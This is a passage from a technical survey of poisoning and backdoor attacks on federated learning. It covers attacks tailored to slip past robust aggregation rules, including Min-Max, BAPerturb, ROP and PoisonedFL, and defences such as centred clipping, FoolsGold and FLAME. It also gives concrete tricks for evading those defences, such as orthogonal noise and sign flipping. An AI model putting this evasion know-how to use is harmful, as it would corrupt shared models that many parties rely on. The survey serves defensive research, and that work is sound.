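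How the attackers shape their updates depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, they shrink the push in one false update until Krum selects it, and use their remaining clients to send similar updates that act as close neighbours. Against a trimmed mean, they can send extreme values instead. If all 12 attackers send very low values for an entry, the server drops all 12, but it also drops the 12 highest honest values. The 26 values that remain are all honest, but their average is about 0.52σ too low. That is three times the effect of the small shift in the example above, and the attackers don't have to disguise their values to achieve it.

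With this approach, Fang and colleagues raised the error of a network trained on MNIST with Krum from 11% to 75%. An attacker who does not know the rule can guess one. Fang and colleagues found that updates optimised against one rule also harmed others, to varying degrees. They also tested a defence that removes the updates that most increase the model's loss on held-out examples before aggregation. It worked against updates tailored to the trimmed mean, but not against those tailored to Krum.

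The trimmed mean and the median also have proofs that their error shrinks at the best possible rate as clients gather more data. Fang and colleagues give two reasons an attack can still succeed. The rate leaves out constant factors, so an error a hundred times as large satisfies the same theorem. The proofs also assume a strongly convex error function, which neural networks do not have.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), removed the need to guess the rule. Their Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks start from the average honest update, add a push in a harmful direction, and search for the largest push that keeps the result within the spread of the honest updates. *DMPA* (2025) gives compact definitions:

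- In **Min-Max**, the false update's greatest distance from any other update must not exceed the greatest distance between two honest ones.
- In **Min-Sum**, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update.

In the example with a million entries, Min-Max allows a total push of about 1,000σ, or one standard deviation per entry, and Min-Sum allows about 970σ. Both are nearly three times the 336σ of the small shift. The allowed push also grows when honest clients' updates differ more. Under Min-Max, a single honest hospital with an unusual update can raise the limit for every attacker, because the limit depends on the two honest updates that are furthest apart.

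These attacks have become standard tests. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (September 2026) still lists *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum as its examples of attacks optimised to pass common defences. But *FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum did little harm in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence. It says this is because both attacks usually amount to reversing the honest update and multiplying it by a factor λ, which depends on the size of the push relative to the honest update's length.

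When clients train for many steps before reporting, λ can be small. With 12 attackers among 50 clients and plain averaging, the average reverses direction only if λ exceeds 38/12, or about 3.2. For a push of 1,000σ, that happens only if the average honest update is shorter than about 240σ, roughly a quarter of the distance between a typical honest update and the average. The harm these attacks can do therefore depends on the ratio of the spread of honest updates to the size of the useful signal, which also determines whether Krum's proof applies.

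### Looking for a shared direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, DnC (divide-and-conquer), which exploits the one thing that colluding attackers have in common. Honest clients deviate from the mean in many different directions, while attackers all deviate in the same one. DnC is a spectral method, meaning that it analyses the directions in which the updates vary most. The server proceeds as follows:

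1. It picks a random subset of the model's parameters, since analysing all of them would be slow, and subtracts the mean update from each client's update.
2. It finds the single direction along which the updates vary most.
3. It scores each client by the square of how far its update extends along that direction, and discards the highest scorers. Their number depends on how many attackers the server expects.
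4. It repeats this with other random subsets and averages the updates that survived every time.

In the running example, Min-Max places the 12 false updates 1,000σ from the honest mean in one shared direction. The variation along that direction, summed over all clients, is (12 × 38/50) × 1,000², or about 9 million σ². The strongest competing direction is roughly that of a single honest client's deviation, which contributes only about 1 million σ², so DnC finds the attackers easily. With the smaller shift of 336σ, the shared direction contributes about 1.03 million σ². This barely exceeds the ordinary scatter, so DnC may discard honest clients instead. An attack that Krum tends to select can therefore also be barely detectable by a spectral method.

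DnC also assumes that honest clients' updates do not share strong directions of their own. In a federation of general hospitals, the updates from three children's hospitals would deviate together, much as those from colluding attackers do, and the server might remove all three.

### Attacks inside the accepted region

Two papers at AAAI 2026, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, extend these attacks to newer defences. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues observe that every defence in effect draws a boundary around the updates it trusts. They distinguish hard boundaries, where the server ignores every update outside them (Multi-Krum, the median, Bulyan and DnC), from softer ones, where it gives suspicious updates less weight.

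The BAPerturb attack first estimates the centre of the trusted region from the update the server sent out in the previous round. Each malicious client then looks for an update that points in nearly the same direction as this centre but lies at least a set distance from it. Finally, the client flips the signs of some entries while keeping the angle to the honest average small. The defence should accept these updates, but they push the model slightly off course in every round, and the damage accumulates.

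Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, with the server sampling a tenth of them in each of 2,000 rounds. The table shows the final model's error rate for the rules in this section. An error of 90% is no better than guessing among the ten classes, and the best results in the full comparison are around 11%.

| Aggregation rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | BAPerturb |
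|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68% | 52% | 90% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Median | 74% | 11% | 75% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Bulyan | 64% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| DnC | 49% | 23% | 15% | 85% |

The new attack, BAPerturb, beats every rule in the table except Multi-Krum, against which the three older attacks did more damage. DnC worked far better against Min-Max and Min-Sum than against the smaller shift of *A Little Is Enough*, as the calculation above suggests. Two newer defences in the comparison, FLAME and RoseAgg, limited the error BAPerturb caused to 18% and 20%.

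Some entries are hard to explain, such as the median's 11% under Min-Max next to 75% under the closely related Min-Sum, and the comparison doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that most older attacks are ineffective when the server samples from many clients. That fits their MNIST results, where *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum left the error below 7% under every defence, but it hardly fits this table. The difference between MNIST and the task in this table may also reconcile the table with the finding in *FedReview*. On an easy task, honest clients agree closely, which leaves little room for an attack that must stay within their spread.

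*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the attack in a small subnetwork of the model, the "pill", instead of spreading a small change over all parameters. The pill contains the parameters that matter most to the model's output. The method applies an existing attack only to the pill, places the result inside an estimate of an honest update, and adjusts the sizes of both parts until the whole resembles honest updates. It exploits the weakness that El Mhamdi and colleagues found in 2018, that a distance measured over all parameters can hide a concentrated change, but it changes many well-chosen parameters instead of one.

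Guo and colleagues added the pill to four existing attacks, including Min-Max and one of Fang and colleagues' attacks on Krum. Against nine aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum, Bulyan and DnC, it more than doubled the model's error rate on average, with both similar and heterogeneous data. Bulyan's second stage checks every entry separately, which should stop large changes to a few parameters, but it doesn't stop changes that stay within the spread of honest updates for each parameter.

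### Is it a tautology that the defences fail?

A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough*, playing devil's advocate, said the paper's message was that "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work", which might be a tautology. A theorem guarantees nothing when its conditions fail. The reviewer wanted an analysis of what exactly was wrong with the hypothesis, and suspected that the honest clients' variance was too high for robust statistics.

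For Krum, the objection is logically right, because the attack does not contradict the proof. If Krum's condition held for 50 clients and 12 attackers, the typical entry of the gradient would be at least 23.6σ, so a shift of 0.34σ would change it by at most about 1.4% and barely affect the model. Baruch and colleagues also misdescribe the assumption they break. They write that existing defences expect attackers to make large changes, which would be an assumption about the attacker, but Krum's theorem allows any false update. The assumption that fails is the one about the honest clients.

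Experiments by Baruch and colleagues show that Krum's assumption did not hold in the ordinary conditions in which researchers were already testing it, so the proof did not cover them. When they shifted every client's parameters by half a standard deviation, with no defence in place, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. Had Krum's condition held, the shift would have been about 2% of the gradient and should have had almost no effect. The same shift cut accuracy by seven percentage points even on MNIST, where clients agree much more. The central claim in the published version's abstract is that the variance between clients is high enough for the attack even on simple datasets. Neither dataset had been split unevenly among clients, which would have made the problem worse.

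On noisy data, Krum consistently chose the attackers and rejected honest clients, and accuracy fell more than twice as far as with plain averaging. Nobody could have predicted this from the theorem's conditions, because a defence that loses its guarantee may still filter out some attacks.

Bulyan's limit of about one standard deviation of the honest updates per entry assumes that those updates are independent draws from one distribution. Baruch and colleagues gave their clients data that fit this assumption. Their attack stayed within the limit and still halved the model's accuracy, because the theorem limits how far each entry can move but not how much accuracy the model loses when all its entries move together.

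## Bias in direction and bias built up over many rounds

The theorem for Bulyan limits how far the result of one round can lie from the honest updates. This limit does not determine which way the result points or how far the model drifts as the server adds up thousands of slightly wrong results, and attackers can exploit both gaps.

### Close to the honest average but pointing the wrong way

A training step improves the model only if it points at least roughly the right way. If g is the true gradient and F the aggregated result, the condition is

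⟨g, F⟩ ≥ 0,

where ⟨g, F⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is negative when the angle between the two vectors exceeds 90 degrees. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that a limit on the distance between F and g does not guarantee this condition, especially once g is short. They named the attacks that exploit the gap inner product manipulation.

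Their smallest example has one parameter and five clients. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1. It is 0.2 from the honest average, as are two of the three honest values, but it has the wrong sign and moves the model backwards. If every honest value were larger by 10, the median would be 9.9 and the honest average 10.1. The error would still be 0.2, but the step would be only 2% too short. The attack therefore works when the true gradient is short compared with the spread of the honest updates.

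Krum fails in a similar case with nine clients. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum picks the update with the lowest score. Each false update scores 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304, so the server applies −0.1, although the honest average is about 0.22.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta let 25 clients train on CIFAR-10 for a while, then had the attackers send the average honest update multiplied by −ε. The most effective ε depends on the aggregation rule. The median is affected by which side of the honest values the false ones lie on, not by how far away they are, and it failed with ε at both 0.1 and 10 when 12 clients were malicious. Krum, with 11 malicious clients, failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but held at 10, because the false updates were then too far from the honest ones for Krum to select. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested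 Krum against a reversed gradient, but they had scaled it to a large length, which Krum can withstand.

How short the gradient must be for the attack to work depends on the rule and the number of attackers. If 12 of 25 clients are attackers and all send values below the honest ones, the median of an entry is the smallest of the 13 honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the smallest lies on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the sign of any gradient entry smaller than that. Krum's theorem does not rule out the attack, because with 11 attackers it applies only if honest updates stay within about 1/59 of the gradient's length from the true gradient. Both rules become easier to attack as training succeeds and the gradient shrinks.

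Plain averaging is less sensitive to the small version of this attack. If 12 of 50 clients send −0.1 times the honest average, the result is 0.74 times the honest average, which slows training but does not reverse it.

### Small pushes that add up

If the 12 attackers among 50 clients from the earlier example repeat their shift of 0.34 standard deviations in every round, they bias an entry of the plain average by about 0.08 standard deviations each time. The honest clients' random errors partly cancel and leave noise of √38/50, or about 0.12 standard deviations, which hides the bias in a single round.

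The biases all have the same sign, so they add up to 0.08 · T after T rounds. The random errors vary in sign, so their sum grows only as 0.12 · √T. The total bias exceeds the total random error from the third round on. After 100 rounds the bias is about 8 and the random error about 1.2, both in standard deviations multiplied by the server's step size.

The drift can stop if the model's error forms a bowl, because the honest gradients pull the model back more strongly the further it moves from the bottom. The model settles where this pull balances the bias. In a bowl with curvature μ, a constant bias b leaves the model at a distance b/μ from the bottom, with an excess error of b²/(2μ), so both are larger in a shallower bowl.

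Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested whether accumulation matters. They ran *A Little Is Enough* against a trimmed mean, a rule it is known to defeat, and then repeated the attack with the sign of the shift reversed in every other round. The false updates were as large as before, but training now converged normally. They also measured the angle between consecutive shifts in the ordinary attack on CIFAR-10. Over 6,250 rounds the average cosine similarity was 0.94, so the attackers pushed in almost the same direction every time. The attackers do not have to plan this, because the shift is proportional to the standard deviations of the honest updates, which are always positive and change slowly.

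A constant bias can also arise without an attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives an example in which honest values follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. A server that takes the median errs by about 0.28 standard deviations in the same direction every round, however many clients it has. The paper also reports training on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with 16 honest clients that computed each gradient from a single image. The median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy because the model learned only the two most common digits, which made up about that share of the data.

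### What a rule without memory cannot know

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some of this error is unavoidable for any method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds. They call such methods permutation-invariant, because shuffling the clients' names separately in each round doesn't change the output. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean are all permutation-invariant.

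The proof sets up two situations that look identical to the server. Take 600 clients and a model with one parameter.

In one situation, every client is honest. In each round, each client has a 1 in 60 chance of drawing unusual training examples, which shift its gradient by about 7.7 standard deviations (σ), and about ten clients do. Their gradients are genuine evidence, and they move the best value of the parameter from 0 to 0.13σ/μ.

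In the other situation, the true distribution contains only the ordinary gradients, and the best value is 0. Sixty clients are malicious, and in each round about ten of them send the gradient that an unusual batch would have produced.

The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases. If it averages everything, it is right in the honest situation and wrong in the other. If it discards the outliers, it is wrong in the honest one. Only the names could help it, because over time the unusual gradients come from all 600 clients in the honest situation and always from the same 60 in the other. For any permutation-invariant method there is therefore a training problem on which the error stays at least of the order of

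δσ²/μ

however long training lasts, where δ is the share of malicious clients.

The theorem is narrower than the abstract's description of attacks "eventually leading to divergence". Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error. That bound grows without limit only as the bowl-shaped loss flattens, and it falls to zero if honest gradients have no noise. The theorem also concerns one specially built problem, so it does not predict how much accuracy a particular neural network will lose.

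The theorem also requires enough attackers to imitate every rare honest gradient, which means at least 4(1 + ln t) attackers for t rounds. Sixty attackers are enough for more than a million rounds, but the 12 in the running example are enough for only seven. The calculation of accumulated bias in that example is still correct, but it does not follow from the theorem.

Memory helps only if the same clients stay malicious. If an attacker can take over different clients in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls a fixed set of clients, and suggest that the operator register participants so that malicious ones cannot return under new names. Registration would not be enough in a large network of phones, where most devices seldom return.

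### Client momentum and centred clipping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t − 1).

Here gᵢ(t) is client i's new gradient, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight on old gradients decays. At β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten rounds, and at β = 0.99 roughly the last hundred.

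If the random errors are independent from round to round, momentum reduces the standard deviation of the honest updates to about 23% of its former value at β = 0.9 and 7% at β = 0.99. A shift of 0.34 old standard deviations then equals about 1.5 new ones at β = 0.9 and nearly 5 at β = 0.99. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must make the shift smaller, so less bias builds up. Momentum thus brings honest clients closer to the agreement that the defences assume. But it does not remove lasting differences between clients' data, and neither does computing each gradient on more examples.

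The server then combines the momentum vectors by centred clipping. It starts from a reference point v, normally its own result from the previous round, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

A client whose update is within distance τ of the reference counts in full. The server shortens any larger difference to length τ, so it doesn't discard any client, and no client can move the result by more than τ/n. In the four-client example from the start of the report, the plain average was (−1, −2), while a reference of (1, 2) and a radius of 1 give about (0.89, 1.78). With a reference of (0, 0), the server also clips the honest clients, and the result is only (0.22, 0.44), which points the right way but is much too short.

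Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum, combined with a suitable aggregation rule, removes the error floor. The average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to

√( σ²/T · (1/n + δ) ),

so it approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the attackers send. The proof assumes that the attackers are a fixed group, that every client reports in every round, and that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

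The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients and has very large constants. It allows a squared error of up to 4,000 · δ · ρ², where δ is the fraction of malicious clients and ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates. With 10% malicious clients, the result could lie 20ρ from the honest average and still satisfy the theorem. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these constants.

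A single clipping step also depends on a good reference point. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) analyses only references that are no further from the honest average than honest clients typically are. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) sets a similar condition and also requires the clipping radius to suit that distance.

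The experiments tested conditions well outside those the theorem covers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 11 were malicious in the inner product manipulation tests and 5 in the others. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy to *A Little Is Enough*. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test. Against both *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, it nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

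These clients took part in every round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) extends the approach to clients that take part only sometimes, and includes a test with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, and a participation rate of 10%. If each client takes part independently with that probability, the malicious clients outnumber the honest ones in about 7% of rounds. A rule that relies on an honest majority gives no protection in those rounds.

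*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes a "shift-back" attack in which the attackers, whenever they are in the majority, all send the vector that leads from the current model back to the untrained one. In the experiments, no robust rule withstood this attack unless the server also clipped the updates, in which case training converged. The paper acknowledges that other attacks might hurt a clipped method more than an unclipped one.

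### An attack built on the server's own history

Centred clipping uses the previous round's result as its reference. The server sends out the model in every round, so a client that knows the step size can calculate the reference from the difference between two consecutive models. Özfatura and colleagues built an attack that exploits this.

They argue that centred clipping had done well against older attacks partly because those attackers place their false updates near the current honest average, while the server measures distance from the previous result. When the server clips such an update, it shortens the whole difference between the update and the previous result, including the harmful part. An attacker who starts from the previous result instead can add a harmful change of length τ without being clipped. Centred clipping also ignores angles, so it treats two updates at the same distance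 from the previous result alike, even if they point in opposite directions.

In the relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP) attack, the attackers take a vector with the same value in every entry and remove the part that points along a target, which is mostly the server's previous result. They scale the remainder, which is at right angles to the target, to a fixed length and add it to the previous result. Momentum was meant to expose attacks that build up over rounds, but it helps this one build up because it makes the server's results change slowly. The right-angled direction therefore also changes slowly, and the pushes add up. Once some of the push gets through, the reference for the next round is poisoned too.

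On CIFAR-10, with β = 0.9 and a radius of 1, the false updates had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the reference, while the average honest update had 0.07. With a radius of 0.1, the figures were 0.77 and 0.20. The false updates were closer to the reference direction in both cases, so a server that looked for updates pointing in an unusual direction would have suspected the honest clients.

Özfatura and colleagues used 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, as in the earlier tests, and assumed that the attackers could predict the honest gradients. With data split evenly, β = 0.99 and centred clipping, ROP reduced accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy fell by only 5% to 7%. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, the trimmed mean with β = 0.99 withstood ROP better than centred clipping did,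 but its accuracy still fell by 35%.

In experiments without momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues found that clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000 worked about equally well. Özfatura and colleagues found instead that training tended to diverge at a radius of 10 or more. At 0.1, with heterogeneous data and strong momentum, centred clipping failed to reach normal accuracy on MNIST even when every client was honest.

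The proposed defence, sequential centred clipping, makes the reference harder to predict. The server sorts the clients by how closely the direction of their updates matches that of the previous result, then divides them into clusters. It forms small groups by randomly choosing one client from each cluster. It averages the first group's updates and clips that average around the previous result. The outcome becomes the reference for the next group, and the process repeats for each group in turn. The attackers know only the first reference. With β = 0.9 and groups of three, accuracy came close to normal under all the attacks tested.

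The order of the groups matters too much. In the published algorithm, if the last group's average lies within the radius, it replaces the reference, so three clients determine the round's result. Özfatura and colleagues also point out that updates from *A Little Is Enough* can end up in several clusters, which puts more than one attacker in the same group. Their tests against ROP used attackers who kept aiming at the previous result, so they don't show what would happen if attackers planned for a moving reference.

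Some later work on momentum does not test against the newer attack, ROP. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) simulates only inner product manipulation and *A Little Is Enough*. The 2025 test with 10% participation adds simpler attacks but not ROP.

### PoisonedFL

The attackers in these experiments usually know what the honest clients are sending. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) drop that assumption in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Their attacker runs fake clients, such as emulated phones, and sees only the global models that the server sends out, not the honest updates or the defence.

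They first asked why earlier attacks do so little against defences. In a simulation on MNIST with a trimmed mean, they counted how many entries of the false update changed sign from one round to the next. With the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% of entries changed sign during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors. Later the share rose above 40%, close to the 50% that random signs would give, and the model recovered. That attack always opposes the model's current direction, so when this direction changes, the attackers start to undo the effect of their earlier updates.

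In PoisonedFL, the attacker picks a random sign for every parameter before the attack begins, and all fake clients push each parameter in that direction in every round. The direction can be unrelated to the training task, because a trained model that moves far enough in a random direction ends up guessing. Over 10,000 rounds, equal pushes with a fixed sign add up to 10,000 times a single push, while pushes with a new random sign each round typically add up to about 100 times. If a defence weakened each push by 90%, the fixed-sign pushes would still add up to about ten times as much as random-sign pushes that faced no defence.

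The attacker must still get some updates accepted, so it adjusts their size in three steps:

1. It calculates how the global model changed in the last round, subtracts its own contribution, and uses the remainder to estimate the relative sizes of the entries in an honest update.
2. It makes the whole false update c times as long as the last change in the global model, starting at c = 8.
3. It checks whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds agrees with the chosen signs more often than chance would allow. If not, it assumes that the server is filtering out its updates and multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

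The check is easy to pass. For a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 signs would match by chance, and 501,200 matches are enough to count as success at the 1% level that Xie, Fang and Gong use.

The PoisonedFL experiments simulated 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, with the server sampling 10% of them per round, and compared the attack with seven earlier ones. Five of the earlier attacks had access to every honest client's update. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has a 90% error rate.

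| Defence | What the server does | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Averages the updates with the closest neighbours | 35% | 45% | 90% |
| Median | Takes the median of each entry | 34% | 61% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values in each entry | 35% | 68% | 90% |
| Norm Bound | Shortens long updates to a set length | 35% | 90% | 90% |
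| FLTrust | Compares updates with one trained on its own clean data | 35% | 47% | 89% |
| FLAME | Clusters clients by angle and drops suspicious clusters | 38% | 43% | 80% |
| FLCert | Takes a vote among models trained by separate groups | 38% | 62% | 90% |
| FLDetector | Removes clients that are inconsistent over time | 34% | 90% | 90% |

Across five datasets and these eight defences, PoisonedFL did more damage than every earlier attack in 32 of 40 cases. FLAME held up best on a dataset of shopping records, where its error rose only from 12% to 28%. On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the honest ones were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

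The size adjustment matters mainly against defences that discard whole updates. With a fixed, enormous size, the attack did about as well as with an adjusted one against the median, the trimmed mean and Norm Bound, but much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector. Extreme values shift the median and the trimmed mean even when they are discarded, and Norm Bound shrinks the malicious update without changing its direction.

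Inconsistency does not explain the weakness of every earlier attack. In the simulations by Özfatura and colleagues, *A Little Is Enough* pushed in almost the same direction throughout. But here it raised the error under the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 only from 34.7% to 35.2%, even though the attackers knew every honest update. A consistent push also has to be large enough to outweigh the honest clients' corrections, and PoisonedFL searches for the largest push that still gets past the defence.

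The eight defences did not include centred clipping with client momentum, so these results do not show how well it would work. We can't predict this from its theorem either, because fake clients made up a sixth of the federation, more than the 10% the proof allows, and most of the tests used heterogeneous data.

Xie, Fang and Gong also designed defences against their own attack. One removes clients whose update entries rarely change sign. It caught the fake clients until they began flipping a random 8% or so of their signs each round, after which it caught none and the model still failed. Another looks for clients whose updates are too similar, but adding random noise to the size of each entry defeated it. Rescaling the model's total movement at the end of training reduced the error, but the error stayed high because rescaling does not change the direction of that movement.

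A later paper, *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), cites PoisonedFL as a reason why defences need "temporal memory and adaptivity". But memory can do more harm than good if the defence is built on a wrong assumption about attackers. FLDetector already keeps a history, but it was designed to catch less consistent attackers, so it classified every PoisonedFL client as honest.

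*STAR-FL* (2026) relies on a similar assumption in one of its checks. The server predicts each client's next update from a running average of its past ones and suspects clients that depart from the prediction. The attackers in its tests plant a trigger every third round, so their behaviour keeps changing in a way the check can detect. A PoisonedFL client pushes the model in the same direction every round, so it should pass this check easily, although *STAR-FL* also uses others.

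Tracking each client's history would not help in a large network of phones, where a fake client may take part only once. All PoisonedFL clients share one list of signs, so the attack stays consistent even then. The server could still look for many similar updates within a round, but attackers may be able to avoid sending them. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients share a goal but never communicate, see no other client's updates and know nothing about the defence. In tests on six datasets, the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

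## Defences built for one kind of attack facing another

Min-Max, PoisonedFL and similar attacks make a model perform badly on everything, while a backdoor leaves it working well except on inputs the attacker chooses. A defence can stop one kind of attack completely and do nothing about the other.

### Two kinds of damage

The theorems behind robust aggregation rules concern the model's average error on the honest clients' data. That data contains no pictures with the attacker's trigger, so errors on those pictures don't affect the average. A model can therefore satisfy such a theorem and still classify every green car with the trigger as a bird.

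Even a backdoor that works every time lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points if one input in a thousand has the feature that triggers it. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, add that the defender often does not know the attacker's goal in advance, and so cannot test for it.

A backdoor may also need only a small change to the model. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, derived this from the existence of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread them. Suppose that altering each of m chosen inputs by at most ε produces the answer the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for new weights in one layer of the network. For ordinary inputs, the layer's output must stay as it was. For each chosen input, the unaltered version must now produce the output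 that the altered version used to produce. Wang and colleagues proved that such weights exist if the layer's responses to all these inputs are linearly independent, and that the weights need to change by at most

ε · √m / ρ.

Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the table of responses, which is low when the layer responds to some inputs in nearly the same way. An attacker with a quarter as many chosen inputs can manage with half the change. The responses can be linearly independent only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, which is a strong condition for a model trained on tens of thousands of images. The theorem explains why a small change can be enough, but it does not give the size of the change in a real network.

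The opposite mismatch arises when a defence against backdoors looks for signs that only backdoor attackers leave, such as many clients pushing towards the same false label. Clients that each send their own random noise leave no such sign but can stop the model from learning.

### Norm clipping

Early backdoor attackers relied on model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model w* and sends its difference from the current model w, multiplied by a boost factor β:

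u = β · (w* − w).

If 30 clients with equal weight report and the server applies their average in full, β is 30. Averaging then divides the attacker's scaled update by 30, which cancels the scaling. Honest updates are small once training has nearly converged, so the next global model is almost exactly w*.

This attack requires a very long update. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed norm clipping, in which the server shortens every update longer than a bound M to length M:

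u → u / max(1, ‖u‖/M).

Sun and colleagues tested a limit, M, on the length of each update. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 writers per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. They assumed that the attacker knew M and kept its updates within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise.

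If norm clipping limits each update to a norm of 3 and the server averages updates from 30 clients, an attacker who controls one client can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. That stops an attacker who must replace the model in one round, but 50 pushes in the same direction could add up to 5 if honest training did not undo them. Norm clipping only slows the attack, so the defence depends on the attacker having little time. Sun and colleagues noted that an attacker with many rounds might have better strategies.

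The protection also varies with the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a bound of 10 on the length of updates reduced a backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without harming the model. With the same bound, three backdoors in a model that predicted the next word in Reddit comments still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. Tightening the bound can harm the model because it shortens honest updates too. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that clipping and noise strong enough to disable its backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

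Later attackers found backdoors that need smaller changes to the model. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), the attacker changes only the parameters that represent a few rare words. Norm clipping disturbed this backdoor a little during training but hardly affected its final success. *FTA* (2023) replaces the fixed trigger with a flexible one, which requires a much shorter update. In that test, the server set its clipping bound each round to the average update length, leaving out the largest and smallest updates, and the backdoor still reached over 98% success on FEMNIST.

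### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, studied an attacker who creates many fake clients, known as sybils. In their simplest experiment, ten honest clients each held the images of one digit, and malicious clients relabelled ones as sevens. One malicious client made the model read 35.9% of ones as sevens, and two raised this to 96.2%, because together they outweighed the only honest client with ones. A defence that allows for a fixed number of malicious clients is little use if an attacker can easily create more, so they designed FoolsGold to work for any number.

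FoolsGold relies on fake clients resembling one another, because they share a goal. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and calculates the cosine similarity between every two totals. A client whose highest similarity to anyone else is s gets a provisional weight of 1 − s. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and applies

weight = κ · ( ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5 ),

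where α is the rescaled weight and κ a setting that is normally 1. It cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. Suppose that each honest client's highest similarity is 0.1 and that of two attackers is 0.95. The provisional weights are 0.9 and 0.05, which become 1 and 0.056 after rescaling. The formula gives the attackers −2.3, so they end up with no weight at all. A further step protects honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. The defence worked even when 990 fake clients faced ten honest ones.

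An attacker can avoid resemblance in several ways. The simplest is to use one client, and Fung and colleagues found FoolsGold weakest in that case, since a lone attacker resembles nobody. They also left out attackers who scale up their updates, on the grounds that other methods detect those. Two colluding clients that both want to send a can instead send a + ζ and a − ζ, where ζ is a random vector at right angles to a. The noise cancels in the average, so the damage is the same, while the similarity between the two updates falls to

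(1 − r²) / (1 + r²),

with r the length of ζ relative to a. At r = 1 the similarity is zero, and if the clients reuse ζ in every round, their totals look equally unrelated. Fung and colleagues describe this trick themselves.

FoolsGold is also poorly suited to attacks on accuracy. In a model with a million parameters, two independent random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.001 of zero. Malicious clients that send pure noise therefore look like the most diverse and trustworthy participants, and receive full weight.

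### FLAME

The designers of *FLAME* (2021) combined several checks, so that a backdoor that passes one might fail another. In each round, the server

1. measures the angles between the models that clients return, groups the clients by these angles, and keeps only the models that point in similar directions;
2. calculates the median length S of all the updates and shortens any longer update to S;
3. averages the remaining updates and adds random noise with standard deviation λ · S, where λ is a constant taken from the theory of differential privacy.

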